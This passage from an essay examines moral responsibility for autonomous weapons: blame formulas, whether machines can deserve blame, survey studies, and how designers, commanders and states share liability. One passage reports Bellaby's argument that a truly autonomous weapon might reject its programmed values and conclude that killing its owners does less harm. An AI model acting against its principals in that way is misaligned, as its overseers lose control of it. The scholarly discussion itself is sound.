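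Designers' scores, too, should reflect what they should have believed, since they decide how much testing to do. If ordinary tests would have shown a 30% chance of a wrongful strike, their score rises from 0.05 to 0.30. Their actual beliefs still matter, because designers who knew of a fault and hid it did something worse than designers who missed it. The formula can't be used to determine which tests were reasonable, so people have to decide that before calculating the score.

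A low score can also mislead. Someone who, for amusement, knowingly takes a 5% chance of killing a stranger has a blame score of 0.05 but deserves severe condemnation. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, and say that moral judgement needs both. President Truman, in their example, was clearly partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but judging whether he acted wrongly also requires asking what else he could have done and what would have followed.

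What we treat as a cause may depend on what we find normal. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) considers a refined definition of cause that allows for this. So after a strike, an unusual software fault may attract more attention than a routine order to launch.

### How much the operator added

Chockler and Halpern's measure looks at one outcome at a time. A system's designers may want to know in advance how much an operator will usually contribute. The engineers Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, calculate this from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a weapon whose software classifies objects before an operator decides whether to attack, their formula is:

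Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is whether the system attacks an object, and Y is the software's classification of that object. H(Z) is our uncertainty about whether the system will attack, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the classification. The operator's share is 0 if the classification fully determines whether the system attacks, and 1 if knowing the classification doesn't reduce our uncertainty at all.

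Suppose the software labels half of all objects as targets, and the operator is equally likely to depart from either label.

| What the operator does | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| Always follows the label | 0% |
| Follows it 99 times in 100 | 8% |
| Follows it 9 times in 10 | 47% |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 100% |

Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a model of an operator who makes the final decision on every attack. The operator has some information that the software lacks, knows how accurate the software is and makes the best possible use of both. When the software was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share fell below 20%. When it was more than three times as good, the share was close to zero. Because the model ignores time, the results were the same whether the operator had to approve each attack or could only stop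 it. In a real attack, the difference might matter a great deal to an operator with only seconds to step in.

The operator's share of responsibility also depends on whether the operator and the designers want the same things. With software three times as good as the operator, the share was under 10% when both set similar thresholds for attacking. It rose to between 40% and 50% when one threshold was more than ten times the other. An operator who cares much more about civilians than the designers did has good reason to rely less on their software, even if it identifies targets better.

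Douer and Meyer conclude that policies of keeping a human "in the loop" can be misleading, because the human may make the final decision and still change very little. Their result supports this as a warning not to assume that an approval button gives someone influence. But the share doesn't measure moral responsibility, as the table shows. An operator who tosses a coin gets 100%, while one who examines every object carefully and agrees with the software each time gets 0%, the same as one who approves everything without looking.

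The formula counts everything the software contributes as automation, including the thresholds its designers chose, so a small share for the operator does not mean the machine is responsible for the rest. If nobody can contact a munition after launch and its software decides each attack, the operator's share is zero, however much the commander knew when choosing the valley. The formula counts that choice only if the analyst includes it as part of the system.

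Douer and Meyer say they measure only causal responsibility, and warn that the law may still hold operators fully responsible for outcomes they barely influenced. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) also distinguishes the calculated share of responsibility from the share people contribute in practice, and examines how responsible people feel. An operator can feel responsible for a death while contributing almost nothing to it, or the reverse.

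### One munition, hand-set and learned

The radar-hunting munition could be built in two versions. The designers of the hand-set version store the radar signatures themselves and write the formula for deciding what counts as a match. The designers of the learned version train a network on recorded signals and then switch off its learning. A commander sends each version into a valley, and each attacks a weather radar.

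If the strike required both the designers' release and the commander's launch, each act scores 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility. This is true of both versions, so learning doesn't affect responsibility on this measure, but it can affect blame. Suppose both design teams put the chance of such a strike at 1%, but the learned version's recordings included no weather radars of the type used in the valley. Adding some would have raised that team's estimate to 8%.

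| Designers' blame | Hand-set version | Learned version |
|---|---|---|
| By what they believed | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| By what they should have believed | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The designers of the learned version look worse because they had more to check and didn't check it. If no reasonable test would have revealed the problem, both of their scores would be 0.01, and it would be fair to blame them less than designers who had skipped an obvious test. The numbers are invented, and a different example could make the hand-set version look worse. A hand-written rule is easier to inspect, but if nobody inspects it, its designers could miss an error such as a wrong signature copied into the list.

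If an operator has to approve each attack, a classifier reduces the operator's share of responsibility in Douer and Meyer's model by the same amount whether designers wrote it by hand or trained it, as long as the two versions are equally accurate and use the same threshold. But the model assumes that the operator knows how accurate the classifier is. That is a bigger assumption for a trained classifier, because its accuracy on the test recordings may not hold in the valley.

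If Hellström is right, people will be more tempted to blame a munition that learns than one that doesn't. But neither can respond to moral reasons, so neither meets Robillard's condition for taking on responsibility or the threshold that Formosa and colleagues describe.

If the army left the learning switched on, the commander and operators would help train the munition as well as use it. If the crew fed it badly labelled signals during a month at a base, and it learned to mistake weather radars for military ones, the crew would share responsibility for the strike. The designers would still have to explain why they let an armed munition learn from whatever its users gave it.

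## Whether the machine itself can be blamed

If a munition attacked a weather radar because it had learned from signals its crew labelled badly, it would have helped to cause the strike. That alone would not make it blameworthy, just as nobody thinks a loose brake cable deserves blame for helping to cause a crash.

### What a machine would need

Suppose a soldier shoots a prisoner. We blame the soldier partly because the soldier could have responded to a moral reason not to shoot, namely that the prisoner had surrendered. We also assume the soldier understood what surrender is and why it matters. And we can demand an explanation, which the soldier may give or refuse to give, or the soldier may admit guilt instead.

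A munition could imitate all of this. Its designers could train it to hold fire when its camera detects a white flag, but it would show little understanding of surrender if it attacked wounded soldiers who had no flag. They could also connect it to a language model that apologised for the attack, but that would not make the munition answerable if the language model had no access to what made the targeting software fire.

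### Acting autonomously without having autonomy

Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, sets a high standard for machines by distinguishing acting autonomously from having autonomy. A weapon acts autonomously if nobody oversees its decisions, even though it works within a framework that people supplied. It would have autonomy only if it could examine and reject that framework. Soldiers have orders and training too, but Bellaby points out that they can always refuse an order, whereas a machine's limits are part of what it is.

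Bellaby thinks learning only hides the limits that a weapon's program sets. A weapon that learns has to extrapolate from the cases its designers gave it, so its decisions move further from anything a person chose. It then seems to decide for itself, and the people behind it seem protected from responsibility. Bellaby calls this an illusion because the program still restricts what the weapon can do.

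A full ethical agent would have to be able to question every principle its makers gave it, including the principle that human lives matter most. To judge those principles it would need a standard, which it would also have to be able to question by some further standard, and so on without end. Its makers could stop the regress by permanently fixing one standard, but Bellaby would then count the machine as a complex automated system.

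People might fail this test too, since nobody chooses all their values from scratch, and we usually question some values by relying on others. Bellaby replies in part that people start with values because they are human, while someone has to program values into an AI. This difference in origin doesn't show that people can revise all their values. A fairer test would be whether a machine can revise some of its values in light of others. The radar-hunting munition fails even this test, since it has no way to evaluate whether −100 is the right score for a civilian hit.

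Bellaby also argues that a machine with real autonomy would make a bad weapon. If it valued every life equally, it might have no reason to favour its owners' side, and it could conclude that killing its owners would do less harm overall. Armies already take a similar risk with soldiers, who can refuse orders or change sides, but armies know much more about what soldiers are likely to value.

### Robots that learn from blame

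Hellström sets a lower standard for holding a machine responsible. He treats moral responsibility as a quality that people assign to one another, and some of the philosophers he draws on think its purpose is to encourage good actions and discourage bad ones. If a robot changes its behaviour in response to praise and blame, he thinks it may make sense to "punish" it. He thinks it may even meet Aristotle's requirement that a responsible agent be worthy of praise or blame. But a change in behaviour doesn't show that the blame was deserved. A puppy may stop chewing shoes when its owner scolds it, whether or not it deserved the scolding.

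Cogley gives a fuller argument in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, which concerns future robots that can tell combatants from civilians and decide whether to attack. He argues that such robots could not rely on fixed rules because human behaviour is too hard to predict. Even self-checkout machines need a person nearby to deal with unusual cases. The robots would make mistakes, so they would need to learn from people's criticism.

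Cogley therefore proposes "machine guilt", an internal state that has the same function as human guilt but need not feel like anything. A robot with machine guilt would represent that it had done wrong and how serious the wrong was, and would reassess its possible actions as a result.

Cogley then asks what blame is for. One function is to judge that an act was wrong, and that judgement could be correct about a robot's act. Another is to get wrongdoers to acknowledge their fault, which a robot could do by telling people that it was changing its assessment. He concludes that a robot with these abilities would deserve blame within the area it was trained for.

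Whether a robot's guilt shows much moral understanding depends on whether the robot recognises a wrong or only registers disapproval. Suppose its commanders blame it for sparing prisoners. A soldier who understood why killing prisoners is wrong could reject the criticism, but a robot that simply avoided whatever people blamed it for would learn to kill them. Cogley requires his robots to be sensitive to moral considerations as well as to blame. But he suggests teaching them with battlefield recordings and simulations that people have scored as more or less morally correct, so the robots would still be learning what people approve of. Children start that way too, and some later decide that the adults were wrong. A robot would also need to be able to reject its teachers' judgments.

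If a robot became a moral agent, a low error rate would no longer settle who was to blame. Cogley imagines an army whose soldiers are so well trained that they meet both of Simpson and Müller's conditions on risk to non-combatants. If one of them committed a war crime, we would still ask whether that soldier deserved punishment. Cogley accepts that Simpson and Müller's approach is enough for current weapons and those likely in the near future.

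### Punishment or retraining

Cogley concedes that treatment is not strictly punishment unless it does harm. He uses "punishment*" for what people could do to a robot instead, such as disabling or destroying it in a way that expresses condemnation. He thinks this could achieve much of what we want from punishing people, including teaching the offender, restoring trust and condemning the act. If we harm human offenders only because they need to feel guilt to learn, he sees no loss in leaving out the harm when a robot can learn without it.

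Retraining a machine can be very different from punishing it, because punishment has to be for something the offender did. Suppose an army has 100 identical munitions, and one of them attacks a clinic. Engineers retrain it with a penalty for such attacks, check that it now avoids clinics, and copy its new settings to the other 99. If that change is a punishment, the engineers have also punished 99 munitions that had not attacked a clinic. They could even have applied the same penalty in a simulation before any of the munitions had flown, simply because they expected such a mistake.

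Publicly destroying the munition that hit the clinic would be more like punishment, because it would condemn one machine for one act. But people can express condemnation by destroying a weapon even if the weapon isn't guilty. An army could publicly destroy its stock of landmines after one killed a child, and the child's family might see this as the army admitting wrongdoing, without thinking that the mines deserved it.

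Cogley also says that designers might make punishment* unnecessary by building robots that correct themselves as soon as someone tells them they did wrong. Retributivists, who think wrongdoers deserve to suffer for what they did, would not let a human murderer off for reforming that quickly. Cogley answers that if punishing* robots makes no sense, we should also examine closely whether punishing people does.

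### What we might owe a machine that deserves blame

Sparrow holds that punishment requires suffering, and Cogley summarizes him as requiring suffering that would trouble us if the machine turned out to be innocent. Armies want these weapons partly to avoid risking their soldiers, but a machine that could suffer in this way would be one more being put at risk. Robillard worries that sending a genuine agent to war could wrong it, and that worry would apply here too. Such a machine might also have a claim against being switched off after the war.

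Cogley thinks designers can avoid this problem by building robots that don't feel pain and have only limited aims. They could leave out the mechanisms that animals need to feel pain from heat, pressure or chemicals. The robots could then deserve blame while having little or no moral status. He adds that we should try to find out whether a robot has such capacities rather than assume it lacks them.

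This answers the worry about pain well, but pain may not be all that matters. A robot that could reject unfair criticism and revise its own values would have something like aims of its own, and thwarting those aims might wrong it even if it felt nothing. So the abilities that would make it reasonable to blame the robot would also make it harder to be sure that an army could ethically use it.

### Whom people blame

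People have long been willing to blame machines. Hellström reports a 1995 study by Friedman and Millett in which 21 per cent of participants held a computer morally responsible for mistakes such as giving patients too much radiation. In a 2006 experiment by Kim and Hinds, people blamed a delivery robot more when it decided for itself whether to continue than when it asked a person to confirm. They blamed it less when it explained its behaviour.

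Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested Sparrow's case of the surrendering soldiers. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany, and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention test, answered too fast or were not native speakers. Each participant read that a general had sent an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and that its pilot had bombed surrendering soldiers. Some were told the pilot was an experienced human, and others that it was an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated how wrong the bombing was, and how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general were, on scales from 1 to 7.

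Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions, but they divided moral responsibility differently. The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Country | Participants | Human pilot more responsible than AI pilot | General more responsible after sending the AI than after sending the human |
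|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

Participants assigned some blame to the AI. Its average rating for moral responsibility was above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany, and not significantly different from the middle in Japan. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings for pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the two versions. So participants seem to have moved blame from the pilot to the general, although a non-significant result doesn't prove that the totals were equal.

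Kneer and Christen write that people partly excuse humans higher in the chain of command when those humans work with an AI. But their participants held the general more responsible for sending the AI than for sending Woods, a human. They held the general less responsible than Woods, who dropped the bomb, which is reasonable if risking a massacre is less bad than committing one.

The study used one story and participants from three rich countries, and earlier experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people blame machines less than humans. It also doesn't show why participants blamed EMEX2. Kneer and Christen suggest that people may have attributed malice or recklessness to it, or may have talked as if it had a mind without believing that it did.

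### How responsible cadets feel

People who work with a machine may see responsibility differently from onlookers. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), military cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack when there was a risk of collateral damage. They reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either of two AIs, but an indirect measure of their sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something, rose in morally difficult situations.

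People tend to judge the time between an action and its result as shorter when they feel they caused the result. Researchers can therefore measure this feeling by asking people to estimate the interval, as in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*. A cadet might feel in control of an attack and still claim less responsibility for it. If real operators react the same way, they may feel less responsible in the situations where onlookers would hold humans more responsible, though the two experiments used different tasks and ranks.

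In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American cadets who worked with an adviser for three months. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, at the civilians' expense, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a person changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

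Every cadet in the experiment received advice, so some might have changed their minds without it. The experiment also measured decisions, not feelings of responsibility. But if a robot can sway a cadet about as much as a person can, influence alone doesn't make an adviser blameworthy. We could ask the human adviser to defend the recommendation, and blame them if they had given it carelessly.

### The retribution gap

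Danaher calls it a "retribution gap" when people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves the punishment. He worries that people may punish an innocent programmer or commander, or lose trust in the law if courts refuse to punish anyone. Manufacturers and users could also exploit the way people assign blame to direct it at the machine. Kneer and Christen think their results support his account of how people react, but the support is only partial because they asked participants who was responsible, not whom they wanted to punish.

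Cogley draws a more hopeful conclusion from similar evidence. If people see robots as agents, punishing a robot might satisfy them, and designers could build robots to encourage this. But a robot that only seems to be an agent would satisfy them just as well, and people's readiness to blame something is poor evidence that it deserves blame. Cogley describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie wrongly told people that they had lost a game. Afterwards, 65 per cent held it accountable to some degree, although the experimenters were secretly controlling it. He also notes that medieval courts executed pigs for murder.

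Blaming the machine can also be convenient. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, people who let an AI take part in deciding how much money to give someone else gave significantly less. Those who thought the AI was more responsible were more likely to involve it. They may have used it to avoid feeling guilty, or blamed it afterwards to justify what they had done, and an officer could do the same with an autonomous weapon.

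In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Kraaijeveld (2019) argues that the desire for retribution can't justify punishing anyone when a robot causes harm and there is no clear candidate for blame. He compares this desire to an implicit bias, and thinks people should take responsibility for having it.

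## How responsibility is divided among designers, commanders and states

No weapon known to be in service can deserve blame, so people and institutions have to answer for what these weapons do. Designers finish most of their work before anyone has chosen a target. Commanders choose when and where to attack but may know little about the software. States pay for the weapons and set the rules. After a wrongful strike, each can blame the others, sometimes with good reason.

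### Designers who refuse and designers who take part

In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), Jai Galliott and John Forge agree that designers can be responsible for deaths their weapons cause. Forge concludes that nobody should do weapons research of any kind, while Galliott thinks designers should take part and build in safeguards.

Forge distinguishes three kinds of purpose a thing can have. Its primary purpose is what the designer made it to do, which for an assault rifle is to kill or harm. A derivative purpose depends on the primary one, as when the mere threat of the rifle stops a fight. A secondary purpose is accidental, such as holding a flower in the barrel. Anyone who designs a weapon is responsible for providing a means to harm, because harm is the weapon's primary purpose.

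Forge thinks designers are responsible for particular deaths only if they had reason to believe that their weapon would be used in the conflict where those deaths occurred. For example, Paul Mauser designed a carbine in 1898, and German death squads used it four decades later in the Soviet Union, where they murdered at least a million people. Forge does not blame Mauser for those murders.

Forge still thinks designing weapons is always wrong. In his view, people may harm others only to prevent at least as much harm, and the same test applies to providing the means to do harm. Soviet factories passed this test when they built T-34 tanks to fight the Germans. But the same model later helped crush an uprising in East Germany in 1953 and the Hungarian revolution of 1956. Since designers can't know all the later uses of their work, he concludes that they can never have good reason to think those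 uses will all be justified.

That conclusion is stricter than his principle. Suppose a design saves 1,000 lives in one war and leads to 100 innocent deaths in another. It prevents more harm than it causes, although some of its uses are unjustified. Forge could reply that designers can't estimate the total harm prevented and caused either. This reply is stronger for software, which is easier to copy than hardware. Copying a tank takes a factory, but anyone who recovers an unencrypted computer from a crashed drone may be able to copy its target-recognition program in minutes.

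Galliott thinks that people with the skill to reduce harm have a duty to use it. If careful engineers withdraw, a less reputable manufacturer may do the work. He suggests that a missile could recognise the Red Cross emblem and abort its attack, or store the locations of schools, hospitals and religious sites. He argues that a complete ban would rule out these safeguards and prevent armies from using autonomous weapons to defend against other autonomous weapons. Forge answers that if everyone obeyed a ban, there would be no such weapons to defend against, and that failing to prevent harm is not blameworthy.

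Forge and Galliott disagree most sharply about an engineer who could add emblem recognition to a missile that the army will buy with or without it. Forge holds that the engineer does nothing wrong by refusing, even if people in a field hospital die as a result. Many people will find that hard to accept. But Galliott's opposing view assumes that the safeguard will still be working when it is needed. If enemy troops paint red crosses on their ammunition trucks, a commander will be tempted to switch it off, and the engineer will have no say.

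Galliott also objects that Forge's reasoning would condemn people who design cars, since cars kill people too. Forge replies that killing is not what a car is for. This is a good answer for cars, but it is unclear how it applies to general-purpose products such as language models and minicomputers. They aren't designed primarily to kill, but their makers may know that armies are buying them.

### Answering for harm without being to blame

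Some designers will take every reasonable care and still see their weapon kill the wrong person. In the 2022 paper *Mind the Gap*, the philosopher Trystan Goetze argues that computing professionals should take responsibility for harms their systems cause, even when they did not intend them and are not to blame. Goetze calls the professionals' connection to the harm "moral entanglement". Similarly, parents whose child breaks a neighbour's window usually apologise and offer to pay, even if they could not have prevented it, and we would think less of them if they only proved that they had been careful.

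If a munition kills a technician at a weather station, its designer might take responsibility by admitting what happened, helping investigators and correcting the software in every other copy. This would give the technician's family more than silence would. It wouldn't identify anyone who deserves punishment, but Goetze's account isn't meant to do that. It also depends on designers being free to speak, and people who work on secret weapons often aren't.

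Criminal law is poorly suited to holding most designers responsible. To convict someone of a war crime, prosecutors usually have to prove intent and knowledge and connect the conduct to an armed conflict. A programmer may have written the faulty code in peacetime, years before the war and for a different customer. Programmers who deliberately made a weapon attack civilians would be much easier to prosecute than those who tested it carelessly. Victims of a careless manufacturer could sue for damages in many countries, but special protections for military contractors can prevent this.

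The legal scholar Afonso Seixas Nunes has examined both programmers' liability and the risk that they become scapegoats. Both concerns are reasonable. If programmers were immune, they would have less reason to report a fault. But an army embarrassed by a massacre might find it convenient to prosecute a junior programmer who wrote some of the code, even if senior officials had cut the testing budget and a commander had used the weapon in a town, where it was never designed to operate.

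### What command responsibility covers

Under command responsibility, an old doctrine of military law, commanders are criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. An American military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita on similar grounds in 1945, after his troops committed atrocities in the Philippines.

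The doctrine of command responsibility is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because it requires a subordinate who has committed a crime. A weapon has no criminal intent, so it can't commit one, and a commander can't punish it in the ordinary sense. Commanders can still be liable for their own decision to attack, and for failing to stop human subordinates who use an autonomous weapon unlawfully. But if a commander launched a weapon carelessly without intending to hit civilians, liability may depend on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, which lawyers dispute.

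Just Security gives an example of how hard such cases could be. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The drones search the area for individual tanks that seem to belong to the formation, and one of their attacks breaks the law of war. It is unclear whether the commander who approved the attack on the formation would be responsible for this later attack. The commander could remove much of the doubt by deciding before launch whether the drones should pursue scattered tanks or turn back.

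Military organisations also use a broader notion of responsibility that does not depend on a crime. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler cites US Navy Regulations, under which a commanding officer is responsible for the ship even when absent from the bridge. If the crew negligently causes a collision while the captain is asleep, the navy may remove the captain for failing to build a crew that could act responsibly without constant supervision. Filler thinks commanders can likewise delegate the execution of an attack to AI, but not their responsibility for it.

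Losing a command is very different from going to prison, though, and the captain may not deserve much blame. The navy's rule mainly shows that an institution can decide in advance who will answer for a failure. Armies could assign this role responsibility for every autonomous weapon they own, including for failures nobody could have foreseen.

Wood (2024) makes a similar point in a reply to the philosopher Isaac Taylor, who had written about collective responsibility for AI. Wood says that, despite the hype about autonomy, one or more people will almost always be obviously responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it. For instance, somebody chose to send the Zaporizhzhia drones towards a petrol station, even if investigators never learn who.

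Wood is right that these weapons do not send themselves to war, a point missed by philosophers who begin their analysis when the machine selects its target. But "everything" goes too far as a claim about blame. Suppose a manufacturer hides a test in which its munition attacked ambulances, and a commander who has read the falsified report launches the munition. The commander is responsible for the decision and may have to explain it, but most of the blame for a dead ambulance crew belongs to the manufacturer.

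### Responsibility as a group

So many people usually contribute to a weapon that it can seem artificial to look for one who is responsible. The philosopher Seumas Miller argues that when people act together towards a shared end, each is individually responsible for the result, though jointly with the others. If four people push a car off a cliff, each is responsible for its destruction, even though none of them could have done it alone. In the same way, Miller would hold the people who design, order and launch an autonomous weapon jointly responsible for the killing they are working towards.

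Miller's account works best for intended strikes. Its implications are less clear for accidents and for people who do not share the goal. The designers, the commander and the operator may all have wanted the munition to destroy military radars, but none of them wanted it to attack a weather station. The company that made the minicomputer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was not acting together with the Russian operators.

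In a 2021 article, *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, Taylor argued that a group may be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does even if no individual can be. A company or an army has its own procedures for gathering information and making decisions, and these procedures can produce a decision that none of its members would have made alone.

Suppose testers find that a drone is reliable in open desert and say so in an annex to their report. Lawyers approve the drone "for the tested conditions". A supply office, which receives the approval but not the annex, lists the drone as approved. A commander in a city checks the list, sees the drone and launches it. Everyone has followed the procedure, but the commander never learned that the approval covered only open desert. It seems fair to blame the army, because it could have designed a procedure that passed this limit on to commanders.

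Critics of collective responsibility worry that it leaves each person with very little responsibility. If a thousand people share the blame for a death, nobody may feel much of it, and a fine paid by a large company may not affect those who made the decision. Part of this worry wrongly assumes that blame is a fixed sum. Under Miller's account, each of the thousand can be fully responsible for their own part. The worry is more serious for Taylor's account, which is meant for cases where no member deserves blame. An army can't go to prison or feel guilt, and taxpayers pay for its mistakes.

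Many weapons are also made by several organisations. The companies that make the parts, assemble the machine and write the software may have contracts with one another and with the army, but they have no shared procedure for making decisions. An account based on group agency then has to treat each organisation separately, but the fault may lie in how their work fits together.

Filler would look for a responsible person even in the case of the missing annex, because some senior officer set up or accepted a procedure in which warnings could disappear. He argues that AI does not inherently create an accountability gap, and that any gap results from a "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". His main worry is that leaders will use software as a "moral car wash", passing a decision through enough calculations and confidence scores that it feels authorised by the technology and no longer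 theirs. Senior leaders can also make scapegoats of junior staff by claiming that they themselves lacked knowledge or control.

Traceability means that investigators can reconstruct how a system reached its output, while accountability means that a person has to answer for the result. AI can improve traceability, since software can log the options it evaluated and rejected more reliably than a frightened soldier can remember theirs. But the log is only evidence, and accountability still depends on somebody being willing to use it.

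The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 support Filler's claim. The identification system's problems were well known beforehand and commanders disciplined nobody afterwards, so the gap in responsibility came from people's choices. His claim is harder to defend when an army tests a munition thoroughly, trains its crews and uses it only where it has worked before, because one strike in many thousands may still go wrong even though nobody made a negligent choice.

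Following the philosopher Michael Walzer, Filler thinks that leaders who cause harm for good reasons still carry a "moral remainder" that they can't pass to anyone else. This resembles what Goetze asks of designers. Filler also warns that leaders can't escape moral responsibility by avoiding AI. A commander who rejects a weapon that better distinguishes civilians from combatants because an older one feels safer may be accepting avoidable civilian deaths.

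### What states owe

International law also makes states responsible for the conduct of their armed forces. If that conduct breaks an international obligation, the state owes full reparation for the damage. Nobody has to identify a guilty soldier or programmer first, which is a great advantage for the families of people killed by an autonomous weapon.

Victims who bring a claim against a state have to show that the attack broke a rule. The law of war permits some attacks that kill civilians, provided the expected harm was not excessive and the attackers took feasible precautions. A state may owe nothing if its army was careful and made an honest and reasonable mistake. Foreign victims usually can't sue a state over its military operations, so they depend on their own government to take up the claim.

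States sometimes pay compensation without admitting that they broke the law. In July 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes, which had an advanced automated air-defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims but did not admit legal liability. A state could do the same for autonomous weapons by promising in advance to compensate anyone the weapons wrongly hit, whether or not somebody was at fault. This would not settle who was to blame, but families could receive compensation before that was decided.

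Before using a new weapon, states that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review whether it would be unlawful. Galliott suggests strengthening these reviews if manufacturers fail to set adequate ethical standards themselves.

### Limits fixed before launch

Most proposals for keeping autonomous weapons in line with human intentions rely on decisions that people make before an attack. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". As Just Security notes, nobody has formally defined this standard, and American diplomats explained in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the situation.

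The more concrete parts of the directive require developers to test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must be able to complete its attack within a time frame and geographic area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator before continuing. A drone without a radio link can't get that input, so its designers would have to make it break off.

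A kill box is a simple way of setting such limits. In American doctrine it is a three-dimensional block of ground and airspace where forces may attack without further coordinating with other units, though they must still obey the law of war. If people keep civilians out of it, as they do with the Phalanx gun's kill box, the machine needs less judgment.

Time matters as much as space, because an empty area may not stay empty. Suppose civilian vehicles enter a valley at random, about once every 50 hours.

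| How long the munition may attack | Chance that at least one civilian vehicle enters |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1% |
| 6 hours | 11% |
| 24 hours | 38% |

A commander who checks the valley and then lets the munition operate for half an hour knows fairly well what it could encounter. After a day, the check is much less reliable. If a larger kill box doubled the rate at which vehicles arrived, the chance of at least one arriving within 24 hours would rise to 62 per cent.

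Limits on time and area don't cover everything a commander intends. A munition can stay within both and still attack a weather radar that the commander didn't mean to target. Commanders also need to limit the kinds of target and specify when the weapon should end its mission.

Kate Devitt, an Australian researcher, proposes a more complete form of instruction called an advance control directive. She models it on advance care directives, in which patients record the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. After careful deliberation, a commander would authorise a weapon's actions in advance for situations that unfold too fast for people to follow or too slowly for anyone to stay attentive. For the radar-hunting munition, a directive might list the permitted signatures, the valley and the half hour, forbid an attack if the camera detects people, and name the officer who approved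 it.

Such a document would make it much easier to establish what the commander intended and knew. The medical comparison is limited, however, because the people in the valley have not agreed to anything, whereas patients make decisions about their own bodies. Also, a doctor can ask the family what a patient would have wanted when the patient's instructions do not fit the circumstances, but the munition can only follow its software's interpretation of the directive.

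Filler thinks people exercise control when they plan an operation and set its limits, as well as at the moment of attack. As machines become too fast to interrupt, responsibility moves to those earlier decisions. If a commander authorises certain kinds of target within defined limits and the weapon stays within them, Filler holds that the commander is still responsible for the attack, having delegated only its execution. The ethical danger is then that commanders define their intent carelessly.

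Filler also warns that a weapon can meet its specification and still give wrong results. An algorithm trained in cities, for example, may reliably flag behaviour that is suspicious there but ordinary in the countryside. In his view, the fault then lies with the person who relied on the weapon's certification without asking whether it applied there. If people can't understand how a system will behave in a given setting, he thinks they can't lawfully or ethically use it there, so a simpler weapon may be the better choice.

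Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, doubts that people can have meaningful control over AI weapons at all. In a 2021 article, *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Artificial Intelligence, and the Problem of Meaningful Human Control*, she argues that people who work within such systems become part of their logic, which favours speed and treats the world as data to process, and that this erodes the moral agency meaningful control needs. Moving the decision to the planning stage doesn't fully answer her objection, because planners use software too. If one program suggests the kill box, another predicts how many civilians will be there and a third ranks the targets, the commander who signs the directive may contribute very little to the decision.

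Filler agrees with much of this description. He worries that moral judgment weakens without practice, and that a software forecast can make a strike seem necessary when it is still a choice. But he thinks disciplined leaders can resist these effects. The Patriot crews' experience suggests that this is hard, since similar incidents continued in tests even after the army changed their training, but it doesn't prove that control is impossible. Commanders have more control when they have time to reject the software's plan, know where it tends to fail and aren't penalized for rejecting it than when they have ten seconds to decide and a quota to meet.

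### American policy in 2026

The American rules are changing. In June 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. According to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the president's memo calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command". That phrase makes clear who gives the orders but doesn't specify how much those people must understand about the weapon.

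The Pentagon had already revised its targeting guidance in April without announcing the change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter on the future that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them now. The chapter also says that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

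A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This does not contradict the chapter, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter describes a possible future. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, also expects AI to determine targets one day. According to the Associated Press, he told a conference that people must first be confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". He was demanding faithful execution, but did not say how anyone would establish it.

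### The United Nations talks

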